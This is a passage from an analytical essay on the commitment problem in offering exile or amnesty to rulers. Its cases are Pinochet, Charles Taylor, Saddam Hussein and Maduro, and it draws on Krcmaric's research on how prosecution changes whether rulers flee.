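Chile's elected government stood by Pinochet, even though its foreign minister, José Miguel Insulza, had spent years in exile under the dictatorship. It asked the House of Lords to respect Pinochet's immunity, which legally belonged to the Chilean state. The guarantees failed in London because Spain and Britain had never agreed to them. Counsel knew of no earlier case in which a national court had refused immunity to a former head of state for international crimes. Since the Lords' ruling, a leader who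 accepts an amnesty at home has to assume that it may protect him only there.

### Return, indictments and hidden money

Spain added more cases of torture committed after 1988, and a London magistrate approved extradition in October 1999. But the home secretary, Jack Straw, released Pinochet on 2 March 2000 because doctors had found him unfit for trial. Pinochet landed in Santiago the next day, got up from his wheelchair and walked across the tarmac to greet the army's commander.

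That August the Chilean Supreme Court lifted Pinochet's immunity as a senator. Judge Juan Guzmán indicted him over the Caravan of Death, but the Supreme Court closed the case in July 2002 on grounds of dementia, and Pinochet resigned from the Senate. In 2003 he gave a lucid television interview that made the diagnosis hard to believe. Guzmán indicted him again in 2004 over Operation Condor, in which South American dictatorships helped one another hunt down exiles.

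Pinochet also moved money abroad in case the promises made to him were not kept. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2005) traced 28 accounts and certificates of deposit at Riggs Bank in Washington and nearly 100 more at other institutions in the United States. Some were in the names of Chilean officers or offshore companies. Investigators found ten false names, and the National Security Archive reports that he used falsified passports as identification with the banks. While he was in British custody and a Spanish court had ordered his assets frozen, Riggs moved $1.6 million for him from London to the United States. It later delivered more than $1.9 million in cashier's cheques to him in Chile.

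The money Pinochet held himself was fairly durable, and he could still draw on it four years after his arrest. But the accounts led to new charges in Chile for tax evasion and false documents, and he lost supporters who had defended his human rights record but thought he was honest. Riggs Bank pleaded guilty to a felony and paid a $16 million fine. The bank and two members of the family that controlled it also paid $8 million to a foundation for victims of his regime.

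Pinochet died on 10 December 2006, aged 91, with several cases pending and no conviction. The arrangement protected his own comfort fairly well. He lived for sixteen years after leaving the presidency, about a year and a half of them in British custody, and never went to prison in Chile.

### Why the copper money lasted longest

Constitutional reforms in 2005 abolished appointed and lifelong Senate seats and let presidents dismiss military commanders again. The right-wing parties had blocked these changes for fifteen years, but they had less reason to do so once their opponents began to fill the unelected seats. Elected centre-left presidents had named some of the appointed senators, and one of those presidents, Frei, had taken a lifelong seat himself.

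The copper law outlived Pinochet by almost thirteen years. President Michelle Bachelet backed a repeal bill in 2009, when high copper prices had already funded new equipment for all three services, according to MercoPress' *Chilean Congress to repeal copper sales law funding Armed Forces* (2009). Another bill, introduced in 2011, stalled in the Senate until 2018. By then prosecutors had charged army officers with fraud, and SIPRI cites an estimate that officers misappropriated about $11 million through irregular purchases between 2010 and 2014. Codelco also had reason to want repeal. It needed to invest nearly $40 billion over ten years, according to Euronews (2019), and because the levy fell on its sales, it owed the money even when it made little profit.

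Congress ended the arrangement in 2019, but on gentle terms for the armed forces. In place of their share of copper revenue, they get a new fund, which Congress must vote on every year and may not set below a six-year historical average. The 10% levy now goes into the general budget. It stays until 2028 and then falls each year until it disappears in 2032.

The military's share grew with the price of copper, unlike the princes' purses, which kept it valuable but also made it conspicuous. The same should be expected of any promised share of a rapidly growing economy, because the gain from cancelling the promise grows with the share. Chile's armed forces were probably able to keep their share, and then trade it for something else, because they remained an institution that every government had to deal with.

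### What the victims lost

Official commissions documented 3,197 people whom the regime killed or made disappear, and the state later recognised more than 38,000 survivors of political imprisonment and torture. For most of the 1990s, courts used the amnesty to close cases brought by victims' families. The decree did not require the military to provide anything in return, including the location of the bodies.

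In one judgment, Chile's Supreme Court defended amnesties in general as a lesser evil, arguing that forgetting certain crimes prevents a greater evil when national peace is in danger. Argentina's experience gives this argument some support. Argentina put the leaders of its dictatorship on trial in 1985, and when courts moved on to lower ranks, army units mutinied four times between 1987 and 1990. Congress cut the trials short, and a new president pardoned the leaders. Chile's army staged two shows of force but did not mutiny.

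Chile's military government granted itself amnesty twelve years before the transition, so the victims' side never traded anything for it. Argentina's democracy survived its army's mutinies, although that army had lost a war in 1982 and was weaker than Chile's. After 1998, Chilean courts convicted hundreds of former officers and agents without provoking a revolt. If peace ever required impunity, it did so only for roughly the years when Pinochet commanded the army.

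This suggests that a temporary guarantee might have kept the peace as well as a permanent one, though Pinochet's colleagues might not have accepted it if they had known it was temporary. The delay also did harm, because witnesses, suspects and parents of the disappeared died while the cases were closed. In 2006, in the case of Luis Almonacid, a teacher whom police shot days after the coup, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the decree had no legal effect. Chile reopened the investigation in 2007, thirty-four years after his death.

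## Charles Taylor's exile and the effect of prosecution on later offers

Pinochet's guarantees at home did not bind foreign courts. Exile, by contrast, is meant to protect a ruler from the next government of his own country, which might punish him. He leaves, and a foreign state protects him, acting as the outside guarantor that India's princes lacked. In 2003 Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted such protection from Nigeria, and it lasted two years and seven months.

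Taylor started Liberia's civil war as a rebel leader in 1989 and won the 1997 presidential election with a reported 75% of the vote. In *Negotiating peace in Liberia*, Hayner (2007), who interviewed many of the people at the later peace talks, explains that voters fully expected him to go back to war if he lost. In effect, they tried to buy him off with the presidency. As president he kept supporting rebels in neighbouring countries, and by 1999 he faced a rebellion in Liberia.

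### The indictment in Accra

By early 2003 two rebel movements were fighting Taylor, and the larger, Liberians United for Reconciliation and Democracy (LURD), was approaching the capital, Monrovia. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) arranged peace talks in Accra, the capital of Ghana, and Taylor chose Abdulsalami Abubakar from its list of candidates for mediator. Abubakar was a general who had ruled Nigeria for a year and then handed power to an elected president. The rebels insisted that Taylor leave but would compromise on everything else. Most delegates arrived believing that he did not intend to go.

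Taylor also faced prosecution in neighbouring Sierra Leone, where he had backed the rebels in the country's war. The United Nations and Sierra Leone had set up the Special Court for Sierra Leone in 2002 to try those most responsible for atrocities in that war. A judge approved a sealed indictment against Taylor in March 2003. David Crane, the court's American prosecutor, made it public on 4 June, the morning the talks opened, and asked Ghana to arrest Taylor.

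Crane told Hayner that he wanted to embarrass Taylor in front of other West African leaders and make it impossible for him to play any part in a deal. Ghana's government was furious because it had guaranteed the safety of everyone who attended. It flew Taylor home the same day on its own presidential plane. Before he left, he told the conference he would step down if that would bring peace.

Almost everyone Hayner interviewed had come to believe that the indictment helped the talks, including people who had opposed it at the time. Jalloh (2015), who briefly served as a court-appointed defence lawyer for Taylor, is more cautious in *The Law and Politics of the Charles Taylor Case*. He gives military and political pressure, and "perhaps" the indictment, as reasons for Taylor's resignation. He also cites Sierra Leone's vice-president, who wrote in a memoir that the leaders meeting in Accra already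 had a way out for Taylor on their agenda.

The two accounts are compatible if the indictment worked mainly by weakening Taylor. It ended his remaining foreign support and discouraged soldiers who had gone unpaid for months. In the acceptance condition, this lowered p, his chance of holding on. On 17 June his delegates signed a ceasefire that excluded him from any transitional government. That clause alone took fourteen days to negotiate, and the ceasefire did not hold.

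### What Nigeria offered

LURD had planned to attack Monrovia in early June and went ahead. Just before a BBC radio interview, its chairman heard that Taylor was flying home, and he used the interview to order his forces forward. He later said that he would have held back if Ghana had arrested Taylor. The American ambassador in Monrovia thought an arrest would have led Taylor's militias to kill hundreds or thousands of people in revenge. Ghana did not arrest Taylor, so there is no way to know whether the chairman or the ambassador was right.

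Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, flew to Monrovia's airport on 6 July and offered Taylor asylum. According to IWPR, an organisation that supports journalists in conflict zones, the American and British governments, the United Nations, the African Union and ECOWAS had pressed Obasanjo to make the offer. Taylor accepted at once but gave no date for his departure and insisted on leaving in an orderly way. The worst shelling of the war began on 19 July and lasted two or three weeks.

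Taylor resigned on 11 August 2003. The presidents of Ghana and Mozambique and the head of ECOWAS accompanied him on the flight to Nigeria. Amnesty International records that he received a house there, in the town of Calabar. Nigeria was already sheltering two other Liberian warlords. One was Prince Johnson, whose men had tortured and killed an earlier president, Samuel Doe, on video in 1990.

Obasanjo announced that he would not turn Taylor over to an international court if Taylor stopped all political activity in the region. But nobody had persuaded the Special Court to drop the charges, and it had no duty to respect Nigeria's promise. Two days after Taylor went into exile, Crane told a reporter that the indictment stood wherever Taylor went and however long it took (Fofana 2003, *War Crimes Court Hunts Exiled Liberian Leader*).

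Jalloh says Taylor believed that leaving would spare him a trial, but Taylor did not need to be very sure of this to accept Nigeria's offer. If he gave himself a one-in-ten chance of holding Monrovia and valued a safe life in Calabar half as much as the presidency, the offer was worth taking as long as he saw at least a one-in-five chance that Nigeria would keep its word. Doe's death was a fair guide to what might happen to him if he stayed and lost.

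### How the protection ended

The pressure on Nigeria started early. In May 2005 the Coalition for International Justice, a campaign group, published a report tracing Taylor's finances before and after his move. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative (2005), which hosted the launch, a Nigerian diplomat said there that Taylor could not stay if he were shown to have interfered in regional politics. That July, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea jointly called for a review of his stay, but Obasanjo still refused to give him up.

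Taylor's exile ended after Liberia elected Ellen Johnson Sirleaf as president. In 2003 the armed factions had rejected her as interim leader, partly because she had spoken of holding the war's perpetrators to account. In March 2006 she asked Nigeria for Taylor. President George W. Bush, whose government had helped arrange the exile, refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria handed Taylor over. Obasanjo announced that Liberia was free to collect Taylor, who then disappeared from his house. Nigerian police caught him near the Cameroonian border, and he was in the Special Court's custody by the end of 29 March.

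The court moved Taylor's trial to The Hague, saying that his presence in Freetown could endanger the region. The trial lasted nearly five years, with 91 witnesses for the prosecution and 20 for the defence, and may have cost close to $250 million. USIP's *The World Becomes a Better Place with Liberia's Taylor Behind Bars*, citing another research institute, compares this with the roughly $13 million a year that Sierra Leone was spending on its entire justice system.

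On 26 April 2012 the judges convicted Taylor of planning crimes in Sierra Leone and of aiding and abetting them. The prosecution failed to prove that he had commanded the rebels or shared a criminal plan with them. He was 64 when the court sentenced him to 50 years. He lost his appeal in September 2013 and is serving the sentence in Britain. In 2015 the court's successor refused his request to move to Rwanda, where its other convicts were.

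Nigeria broke its promise to protect Taylor, and the United States helped make it do so. Taylor may well have broken his own promise to stay out of politics, but Nigeria acted on Liberia's request and did not give that as its reason. Neither the court nor Sirleaf had promised him anything, much as Indira Gandhi had not signed the covenants with the princes.

### What Liberia gained

The warring parties signed a comprehensive peace agreement on 18 August 2003, a week after Taylor left. It was roughly Liberia's fifteenth since 1990. Most of the earlier ones had held for a few weeks or less, but this one lasted. Hayner thinks the most important difference was Taylor's absence.

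Taylor's house was a small part of the concessions. The factions got most of the ministries in a two-year transitional government, though the first draft of the agreement had excluded them. Witnesses told Hayner that a faction delegate who couldn't get the ministries he wanted telephoned the front and ordered more shelling of Monrovia. The other delegates watched the mortar rounds land live on television and then gave him what he asked for. Alice makes the same kind of threat against the animals, but the delegate carried his out on people.

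The faction leaders did not insist on an amnesty, and the agreement contains none. They cared more about getting posts than about legal protection, Liberia's courts were very weak, and all sides assured one another that nobody planned prosecutions. They turned out to be safer than Taylor, the only Liberian the Special Court sought to try. Liberia's truth commission recommended trials in 2009, but six years later the country still had no court to hold them. Prince Johnson came home from exile in Nigeria, won a Senate seat in 2005 and died in 2024 without facing trial for Doe's murder.

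Liberia kept the peace it had gained from Taylor's departure even after Nigeria gave him up. By then he had no army. Any harm from the broken promise fell on other countries, whose rulers could see what had happened to him.

### Rulers who no longer flee

The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric has tried to measure that effect. His *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018) starts with rulers who retired comfortably abroad. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera, and Idi Amin of Uganda, under whom several hundred thousand people died, to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Krcmaric argues that Pinochet's arrest in 1998 ended the assurance that such rulers would be safe abroad. His main finding, in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), is that rulers responsible for atrocities are now about six times less likely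 than other rulers to flee abroad, whereas the two groups used to flee at almost the same rate.

*The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014), an earlier draft of the study, records whether each leader in the world went into exile in each year from 1960 to 2010. It classes a leader as culpable from the year in which agents of his state began a campaign that intentionally killed at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group. It then compares how often culpable leaders and all others went into exile, separately for 1960 to 1997 and for 1998 to 2010, controlling for the intensity of any civil war, attempts to overthrow the leader, how closely the country voted with the West at the United Nations, and whether it was a democracy.

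The draft also tests whether civil wars last longer under culpable leaders. The table converts its estimates into ratios, where 1 means no difference between culpable and other leaders. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far chance could have moved each figure.

| Culpable leaders compared with others | 1960–1997 | 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of going into exile in a given year | 0.93 (0.55 to 1.57) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.65) |
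| Rate at which their civil wars end | 0.79 (0.57 to 1.11) | 0.52 (0.31 to 0.87) |

The fall in exile is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because few leaders go into exile in any year. The data are consistent with anything from a drop of about a third to a more than fortyfold drop. The estimate was sevenfold in the draft and sixfold in the published article, but neither figure is much more informative than "several times".

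The result on war length is weaker. Krcmaric reports no relationship before 1998 and a significant one afterwards, but the two estimates have the same sign, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance.

Krcmaric tested the most obvious rival explanation, the end of the Cold War, and found no difference between the two groups from 1989 to 1997 either. He also used the data to estimate when culpable leaders stopped fleeing, and the sharpest break came at 1997, the last year before Pinochet's arrest. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) also dates from 1998. Krcmaric thinks it mattered less because the court began work only in 2002 and has no police, though which event made rulers nervous hardly matters for designing an exile offer.

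### Why some rulers fight on

Krcmaric's explanation is a version of the commitment problem. Exile puts a ruler beyond the reach of his old opponents, but it leaves him dependent on a host who gains little from sheltering him. Light pressure from other governments is therefore enough to make the host give him up. A ruler who stays in office has an army to protect him and much more at stake. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, stayed in power for ten years after the ICC first issued a warrant for him in 2009.

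Suppose a ruler values safe exile half as much as keeping power, and places no value on being defeated or handed over. If he is sure exile will be safe, he fights only when his chance of winning is better than 50%. If he thinks there is a 75% chance that his host will give him up, exile is worth an eighth as much as power, and he fights whenever his chance of winning is better than 12.5%. A ruler who is very likely to lose then keeps fighting because surrender has become almost as bad as defeat, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection.

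Foreign governments cannot easily restore trust in exile offers by promising not to prosecute. A court can bring charges years later, and a new government can put pressure on the host. So a ruler who has killed many people should worry even if nobody has indicted him yet.

Krcmaric contrasts two rulers threatened by the Arab Spring in 2011. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had used comparatively little force against protesters, flew to Saudi Arabia. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who faced an ICC warrant, had offers of sanctuary from several states but fought until rebels killed him. Krcmaric calls this tentative evidence, which seems right because Gaddafi also had more money and a more loyal army, and might have fought anyway.

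Taylor doesn't fit the pattern well, since he accepted exile five years after Pinochet's arrest and two months after his own indictment became public. This is probably because an indictment affects both sides of the acceptance condition. It makes the promise of a safe exile less believable, but it also weakens the ruler at home. For Taylor, who was already losing, the second effect seems to have been larger. A ruler with a paid army and oil income might instead refuse exile.

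Leaders who had not committed atrocities went into exile about as often after 1998 as before. Exile is therefore still a fairly believable offer to the general from the first section if he has not yet shot anyone, but much less so once he has. The others should make their offer before the coup, not during it.

### Whether courts deter atrocities

Fear of prosecution keeps guilty rulers fighting, but it might also deter other rulers from committing atrocities. Krcmaric argues that it both prolongs wars and reduces atrocities, which he calls a dilemma. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), later a book of the same title, he finds that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before.

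This evidence is weaker than the evidence on exile, where innocent leaders provide a comparison group. Here the comparison is between two periods, and much else changed between them, including the end of superpower support for many brutal governments.

Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons also found evidence of deterrence in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), which studied killings of civilians in countries with civil wars. Governments killed fewer civilians after their countries joined the court, and its investigations seemed to restrain them further. Among rebels, the effect was mostly limited to groups that wanted to be recognized as legitimate. Governments that join the court may already be less likely to kill civilians, and this is hard to rule out completely.

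Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink studied trials more generally and found that countries that prosecuted human rights abuses after a transition became less repressive than those that did not. They also concluded that trials did not make conflicts worse. Krcmaric objects that they studied only countries already moving to peace or democracy, so their sample would leave out any country whose ruler refused to leave because he feared a trial.

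Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, doubts that courts prolong bad rule. In his model, some rulers would rather surrender to the court than stay and face their enemies. Once the court exists, a foreign state can refuse such a ruler asylum, knowing that he will leave power anyway. In the model, the prospect of prison instead of comfortable exile deters a few atrocities. Krcmaric replied in 2014 that no head of state had ever voluntarily surrendered to an international court. He added that the model assumes a host suffers no consequences for sheltering a fugitive, but Obasanjo did.

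Courts probably prevent some atrocities, but they probably also make some wars longer. Anyone hoping to buy out a ruler loses a useful offer, safe exile, for the rulers who are most dangerous to leave in power. A reviewer of Krcmaric's book in The Foreign Service Journal (2021) expects civil wars to become longer but possibly less violent, and nobody seems to have estimated whether that saves lives overall.

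### Finding a host who can resist pressure

Rulers can still look for a better host. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2017) summarises data collected by Abel Escribà-Folch and Krcmaric on where every dictator who went into exile since 1946 ended up. Fifty-two countries have taken in at least one, and the United States, Britain, Russia, Argentina and France have each taken at least five. Three of those five are Western democracies that now have courts willing to hear such cases. *The Narrowing Path* (2024), which has not yet been peer reviewed, finds that rebel leaders implicated in serious abuses now choose destinations where they are less likely to face prosecution, and have fewer to choose from.

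The mediators who persuaded Yahya Jammeh to leave the Gambia in January 2017 seem to have learned from Taylor's case. Jammeh had lost an election and refused to go, and West African troops were on their way. The United Nations, the African Union and ECOWAS issued a joint declaration promising to protect him from harassment and to shield any country that took him in from pressure and sanctions. Pressure on host countries is the weak point that Krcmaric identified. Jammeh went to Equatorial Guinea, which has not joined the ICC.

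Bashar al-Assad found a stronger protector in Russia. He ruled Syria through a civil war in which his forces killed huge numbers of civilians, and in 2014 Russia and China vetoed a United Nations resolution that would have sent the case to the ICC. When rebels reached Damascus in December 2024, he fled to Moscow. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, cites reports that his life there includes fine dining, luxury shopping and video games.

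Assad had already lost when he fled to Russia, so he had no power left to trade and his exile was not really a buyout, but it shows what makes a guarantor credible. Western governments had already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, so they could do little more to make it give him up, and its president has been under an ICC warrant since 2023. Russia also has a reason to keep protecting him, because its other client rulers are watching. It sheltered Askar Akayev of Kyrgyzstan for 16 years after a revolution in 2005, and it still shelters Viktor Yanukovych, whom Ukraine's revolution drove out in 2014. Nigeria had much less reason to care about its reputation as a refuge.

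Even so, Assad depends entirely on Russian interests. Russia wants to keep its military bases in Syria, so the new Syrian government has something to offer in exchange for him.

A host strong enough to protect an exiled ruler may also be strong enough to send him back. In *I'll Be Back?*, Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023) compare countries and argue that exiled rulers can destabilise the states they left and increase conflict there. Nigeria tried to prevent this by banning Taylor from political activity. An ideal host would protect the ruler and restrain him equally firmly, but it is hard to think of one that has done both for long.

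### A cash prize for leaving on time

Mo Ibrahim, a Sudanese-born businessman who made his fortune in African mobile phones, set out to reward leaders who leave office without being forced out. He had noticed that many African presidents could not expect a comfortable retirement, which gave them a reason to steal or to stay in power. His foundation's prize, first awarded in 2007, pays $5 million over ten years, and at its launch it also included $200,000 a year for life after that. To a winner who values a payment 5% less for each year of delay, the ten annual payments are worth about $4 million up front.

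Candidates for the prize must be former African heads of state or government who won democratic elections, served only the term their constitution allowed, left office within the past three years and showed exceptional leadership. An independent committee chooses the winner, and between 2007 and 2020 it awarded the prize in six years and withheld it in eight. The first winner, Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, had flown with Taylor to Nigeria. Sirleaf, who had asked Nigeria to return him, was the fifth.

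There is little sign that the money has persuaded any leader to leave office. Chissano left in 2005, before the prize existed. The other five stepped down after reaching their term limits, as they would probably have done anyway. In 2015, with the prize well established, the presidents of Burundi, Rwanda and the Republic of Congo all found ways around their term limits, and the committee named no winner that year. A few leaders may have left quietly in the hope of winning, but no study seems to have isolated such an effect.

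The prize solves part of the commitment problem, because a private foundation abroad pays it and the winner's successor cannot cancel it. But a president cannot count on winning, and $5 million is small compared with what a corrupt one can take. The prize also offers no protection from prosecution, so it would not help a ruler in Taylor's position. Mahamadou Issoufou, the most recent of the six winners, received it for Niger's first handover between elected presidents, in 2021. Soldiers overthrew his successor two years later. The prize gave the soldiers no reason to hold back, because only elected leaders can win it.

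## Exile offers backed by military threat: Iraq in 2003 and Venezuela in 2025

Charles Taylor accepted exile while rebels were closing in on his capital. Five months earlier, the Iraqi president Saddam Hussein had refused to leave with more than a quarter of a million American and British troops on his borders. In 2025 Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, reportedly let an American deadline for safe passage expire. American soldiers later captured both Saddam and Maduro. Under the acceptance condition, threats this large should have made both rulers cheap to buy out, because they lowered each man's real chance of keeping power.

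### The offers to Saddam Hussein

In early 2003 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it believed Saddam Hussein was hiding. Several Arab governments wanted to avoid a war by persuading him to leave, and Saudi Arabia seems to have led the effort. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Is Backing Exile for Hussein*, President George W. Bush said that January that he would welcome Saddam's departure. A senior State Department official said that, as far as he could tell, nobody had put the idea to Saddam. Edward Walker, a former American ambassador to Egypt, thought any deal would have to include Saddam's two sons and would amount to house arrest, and that whether they accepted would depend partly on "how golden the cage was".

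On 1 March 2003, at an Arab League summit in Egypt, the United Arab Emirates became the first Arab state to publicly propose exile for Saddam Hussein. Under the terms reported in the Irish Times' *UAE proposes exile for Saddam Hussein*, Saddam and his top aides would leave within two weeks of accepting, with "all suitable privileges" and internationally binding guarantees against prosecution. All other Iraqis would receive an amnesty, and the Arab League and the United Nations would supervise the country for a transitional period.

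The League refused to discuss the proposal, as Dawn reported in *Arab summit exposes divisions*. Iraq called the proposal "ridiculous", and a newspaper run by Saddam's elder son, Uday, called the Emirates a snake and an American agent.

On 17 March Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. In the speech (White House, *President Says Saddam Hussein Must Leave Iraq Within 48 Hours*, 2003), he offered them no immunity and warned that "war criminals will be punished". The next day his press secretary said the coalition would disarm Iraq "no matter what", even if Saddam left. Iraq rejected the ultimatum and the invasion began on 19 March. American soldiers captured Saddam that December, and the new Iraqi government hanged him three years later.

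The Emirates offered immunity but could not make the United States, which was threatening to invade, respect it. The United States could have made the promise much more believable by endorsing it, but would not do so.

### The reported price of a billion dollars

The claim that Saddam would leave for money comes mainly from a conversation between Bush and the Spanish prime minister, José María Aznar, at Bush's ranch in Crawford, Texas, on 22 February 2003. The Spanish newspaper El País published a transcript in 2007. In the translation in Danner's *The Moment Has Come to Get Rid of Saddam* (2007), Bush tells Aznar that the Egyptians are talking to Saddam, and that it seems he would go into exile if he could take $1 billion and all the information he wanted about weapons of mass destruction. Aznar asks whether exile would come with a guarantee. Bush answers "No guarantee" and calls Saddam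 a thief, a terrorist and a war criminal.

Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's national security adviser at the time, later told an interviewer that an Arab state had reported Saddam would take a billion dollars to leave, and that "we said, deal". Bush wrote in his memoir that a Middle Eastern government had offered to send Saddam to Belarus with $1 billion to $2 billion, and that the plan looked promising for a time. The Cato Institute quotes both accounts and notes that Bush's evidence that Saddam refused is odd. Bush cites the torture and killing of a dissident, which shows that Saddam was cruel but not that he would have turned down the money.

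Washington received a report that Saddam could be bought off, but nobody has shown that it was true. Danner points out that the Egyptians and Saudis who passed on such messages had their own reasons to want Saddam gone and the rest of his regime intact. Bush put the chance that Saddam would be dead or gone by the end of March at 15%.

Rice's "deal" and Bush's "no guarantee" can both be accurate. In January David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes, had said it might be good policy to let Saddam go into exile but wrong to assure him he would escape justice. Bush seems to have taken roughly that position, under which Saddam could go and the United States would remain free to pursue him.

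The historian Juan Cole thinks this ended any chance of a deal, arguing in *Bush-Aznar Transcript* (2007) that nobody in his right mind would flee without guarantees. Saddam reportedly wanted to take money and documents with him. Cole's explanation is that the money would help protect him from extradition, and the documents might embarrass American officials who had tolerated his weapons programmes in the 1980s. If Cole is right, Saddam was asking for a way to enforce the bargain himself, but Cole is guessing at the motive for a request that Saddam may never have made.

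In 2005, the Emirati official Mohammed bin Zayed, whose father had proposed the exile plan, claimed in a television documentary that Saddam and the main powers had all agreed to it within 24 hours, but that the Arab League had then blocked it. Krane reports in *Saddam accepted pre-war secret exile* that a second Emirati official confirmed the story anonymously.

This account is hard to reconcile with what Saddam did next. He could have left without the League's approval during the more than two weeks between the summit and the ultimatum, or in the 48 hours after it. Baghdad's loud rejections are weaker evidence, because a ruler who fears a coup cannot let his officers know that he is thinking of leaving.

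### What Saddam expected to happen

After the war, American researchers interviewed senior Iraqis and studied thousands of captured documents. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray published part of the resulting military study as *Saddam's Delusions*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary, Saddam remained convinced, even with troops massed on his borders, that the United States would not invade, or that his regime would survive if it did. He worried more about a coup than about an invasion.

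An extract from the study in the NZ Herald attributes Saddam's confidence mainly to his belief that France and Russia would prevent an invasion to protect their economic interests. His officers had also been sending him optimistic assessments for years. As Caplan described, people around a dictator have good reason to tell him what he wants to hear.

The National Interest's *Understanding Saddam*, which draws on interviews with Iraqi officers, reports that Saddam expected a short punitive bombing campaign like the one in December 1998, perhaps with a limited attack on the southern oil fields. If ground troops came, he thought his forces would stop them far from Baghdad while France or Russia arranged a ceasefire.

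Saddam misjudged the threat badly. He was counting on friendly governments with vetoes in the UN Security Council, but the Crawford transcript shows that Bush had already told Aznar "we'll go" if anyone used a veto. Saddam could not have known what Bush said in private, but he discounted the troops, which were a public and very expensive signal.

Some of this evidence may be unreliable, because captured officers had every reason to blame the defeat on Saddam's poor judgment, and his pep talks to his generals were partly for show. But the study also relies on his private statements. Saddam did take the danger seriously enough to start cooperating fully with weapons inspectors in the last months before the war, but by then he had lied so often that nobody believed him.

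### Why he refused

Money was probably not the obstacle. In Cole's translation, Bush tells Aznar that a peaceful end would save $50 billion. Saddam's reported price was 2% of that, so the US could have offered many times more and still saved money.

The missing guarantee is a better explanation, and Danner and Cole both stress it. But it would have mattered only if Saddam had believed the threat. If he valued safe exile half as much as power and put his chance of surviving in office at 80%, even a perfectly reliable guarantee would not have moved him, because staying offered 80% of the value of power and exile only 50%. If he had put his chance of surviving at 5%, he should have left even if he thought the promise of safety had only a one-in-five chance of holding.

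The evidence therefore points mostly to misjudgment. Nobody can say whether he would have refused a good guarantee if he had had accurate information, because he had neither.

Saddam may also have cared more about power or honour than comfort. He had said he would rather die than go into exile, and Iraq's ambassador in Moscow promised that Saddam would fight "till the last drop of blood". American intelligence analysts expected the same. Yet when soldiers found him hiding underground in December 2003, he had a pistol and did not use it. This weakens the idea that no offer could have worked, but does not disprove it, because he could have found exile shameful without being ready to die to avoid it.

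### Maduro's telephone call

Maduro had governed Venezuela since 2013 and had faced drug-trafficking charges in the United States since 2020. In July 2024 he claimed re-election in a vote that independent observers said the opposition had won overwhelmingly. The following month the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, offered his government guarantees and safe passage in return for a negotiated transition, and Panama's president offered to let Maduro pass through on his way to another country. American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States had discussed pardons for Maduro and his closest allies. The State Department said it had made no offer of amnesty since the election, and Maduro stayed in power.

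In the second half of 2025, Donald Trump's government put Nicolás Maduro under military pressure. It attacked boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, threatened operations on land, and offered $50 million for information leading to his arrest. The two men spoke by telephone in late November. Both later confirmed the call publicly, but neither described the terms they had discussed. Trump said only that the call had gone neither well nor badly.

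Everything else about the call comes from unnamed people. The Reuters article *Trump rejected Maduro requests on call, options narrow for Venezuela leader* (Parraga, Spetalnick and Kinosian, 2025) relied on four people briefed on the call. Legal Insurrection's *Trump Issues Ultimatum to Maduro, Land Operations Appear Imminent* (2025) quotes the Miami Herald's separate sources.

| What Maduro reportedly asked for | Who reported it |
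|---|---|
| Full legal amnesty for himself and his family, an end to American sanctions, and an end to a case at the ICC | Three people, to Parraga and colleagues |
| An end to sanctions on more than 100 Venezuelan officials | Three people, to Parraga and colleagues |
| An interim government under his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, before new elections | Two people, to Parraga and colleagues |
| Amnesty for himself and his group for any crimes they had committed | Miami Herald sources, in Legal Insurrection |
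| Continued control of the armed forces, in return for free elections | Miami Herald sources, in Legal Insurrection |

According to these accounts, Trump rejected most of the requests in under 15 minutes. He gave Maduro a week to leave with his family for any destination he chose. The week ended on 28 November, and the next day Trump declared Venezuela's airspace closed.

The two accounts of Maduro's requests differ. In the Reuters version, he was ready to leave the country if his safety was guaranteed. In the Herald's version, his group would have kept control of the army, as the Sandinistas did in Nicaragua after Violeta Chamorro defeated them in the 1990 election, and much as Pinochet did in Chile. The Herald's sources cite the later return to power of the Sandinista leader, Daniel Ortega, as a reason for refusing. Both versions may be true, since negotiators often ask for more than they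 expect, but people who wanted to justify the coming attack also had a motive to make Maduro's demands sound impossible.

### Why Maduro stayed

No account of the call mentions a payment. If the reports are right, the offer gave Maduro too little protection, since he wanted amnesty and got only a week of safe passage. Trump could have granted some of what Maduro asked for. On the day the deadline expired, he announced a pardon for Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras who was serving 45 years in an American prison for drug trafficking. But Trump could not have ended a case at the ICC, which the United States has never joined. Even the UN Security Council can only suspend an ICC case for a year at a time.

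Maduro also had good reason to doubt an offer of safe passage, because the charges and the reward would have remained in place even if he reached a friendly country. Krcmaric found that rulers responsible for atrocities have become much less willing to flee abroad, and the ICC was already examining Maduro's government for crimes against humanity. Still, he could reportedly choose his destination, and Bashar al-Assad had been living safely in Moscow for almost a year. If Russia had been willing to protect Maduro, he would not have needed the Americans to promise much, though Russia could later have handed him over as part of a deal.

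Maduro probably misjudged the threat too. On 3 December, five days after the reported deadline, he called the conversation "respectful and cordial" and said he would welcome diplomacy, as The Financial Express reports. His government had asked for a second call. He seems to have believed he had time to bargain, although he could hardly have sounded frightened in public. Captured records largely settled this question for Saddam, but none are available for Maduro. He may also have prepared for the wrong attack. An analyst in RUSI's *Trump announces Maduro captured* thought his armed forces had spent five months getting ready for war, but the attack was a one-night raid, against which a large army is little use.

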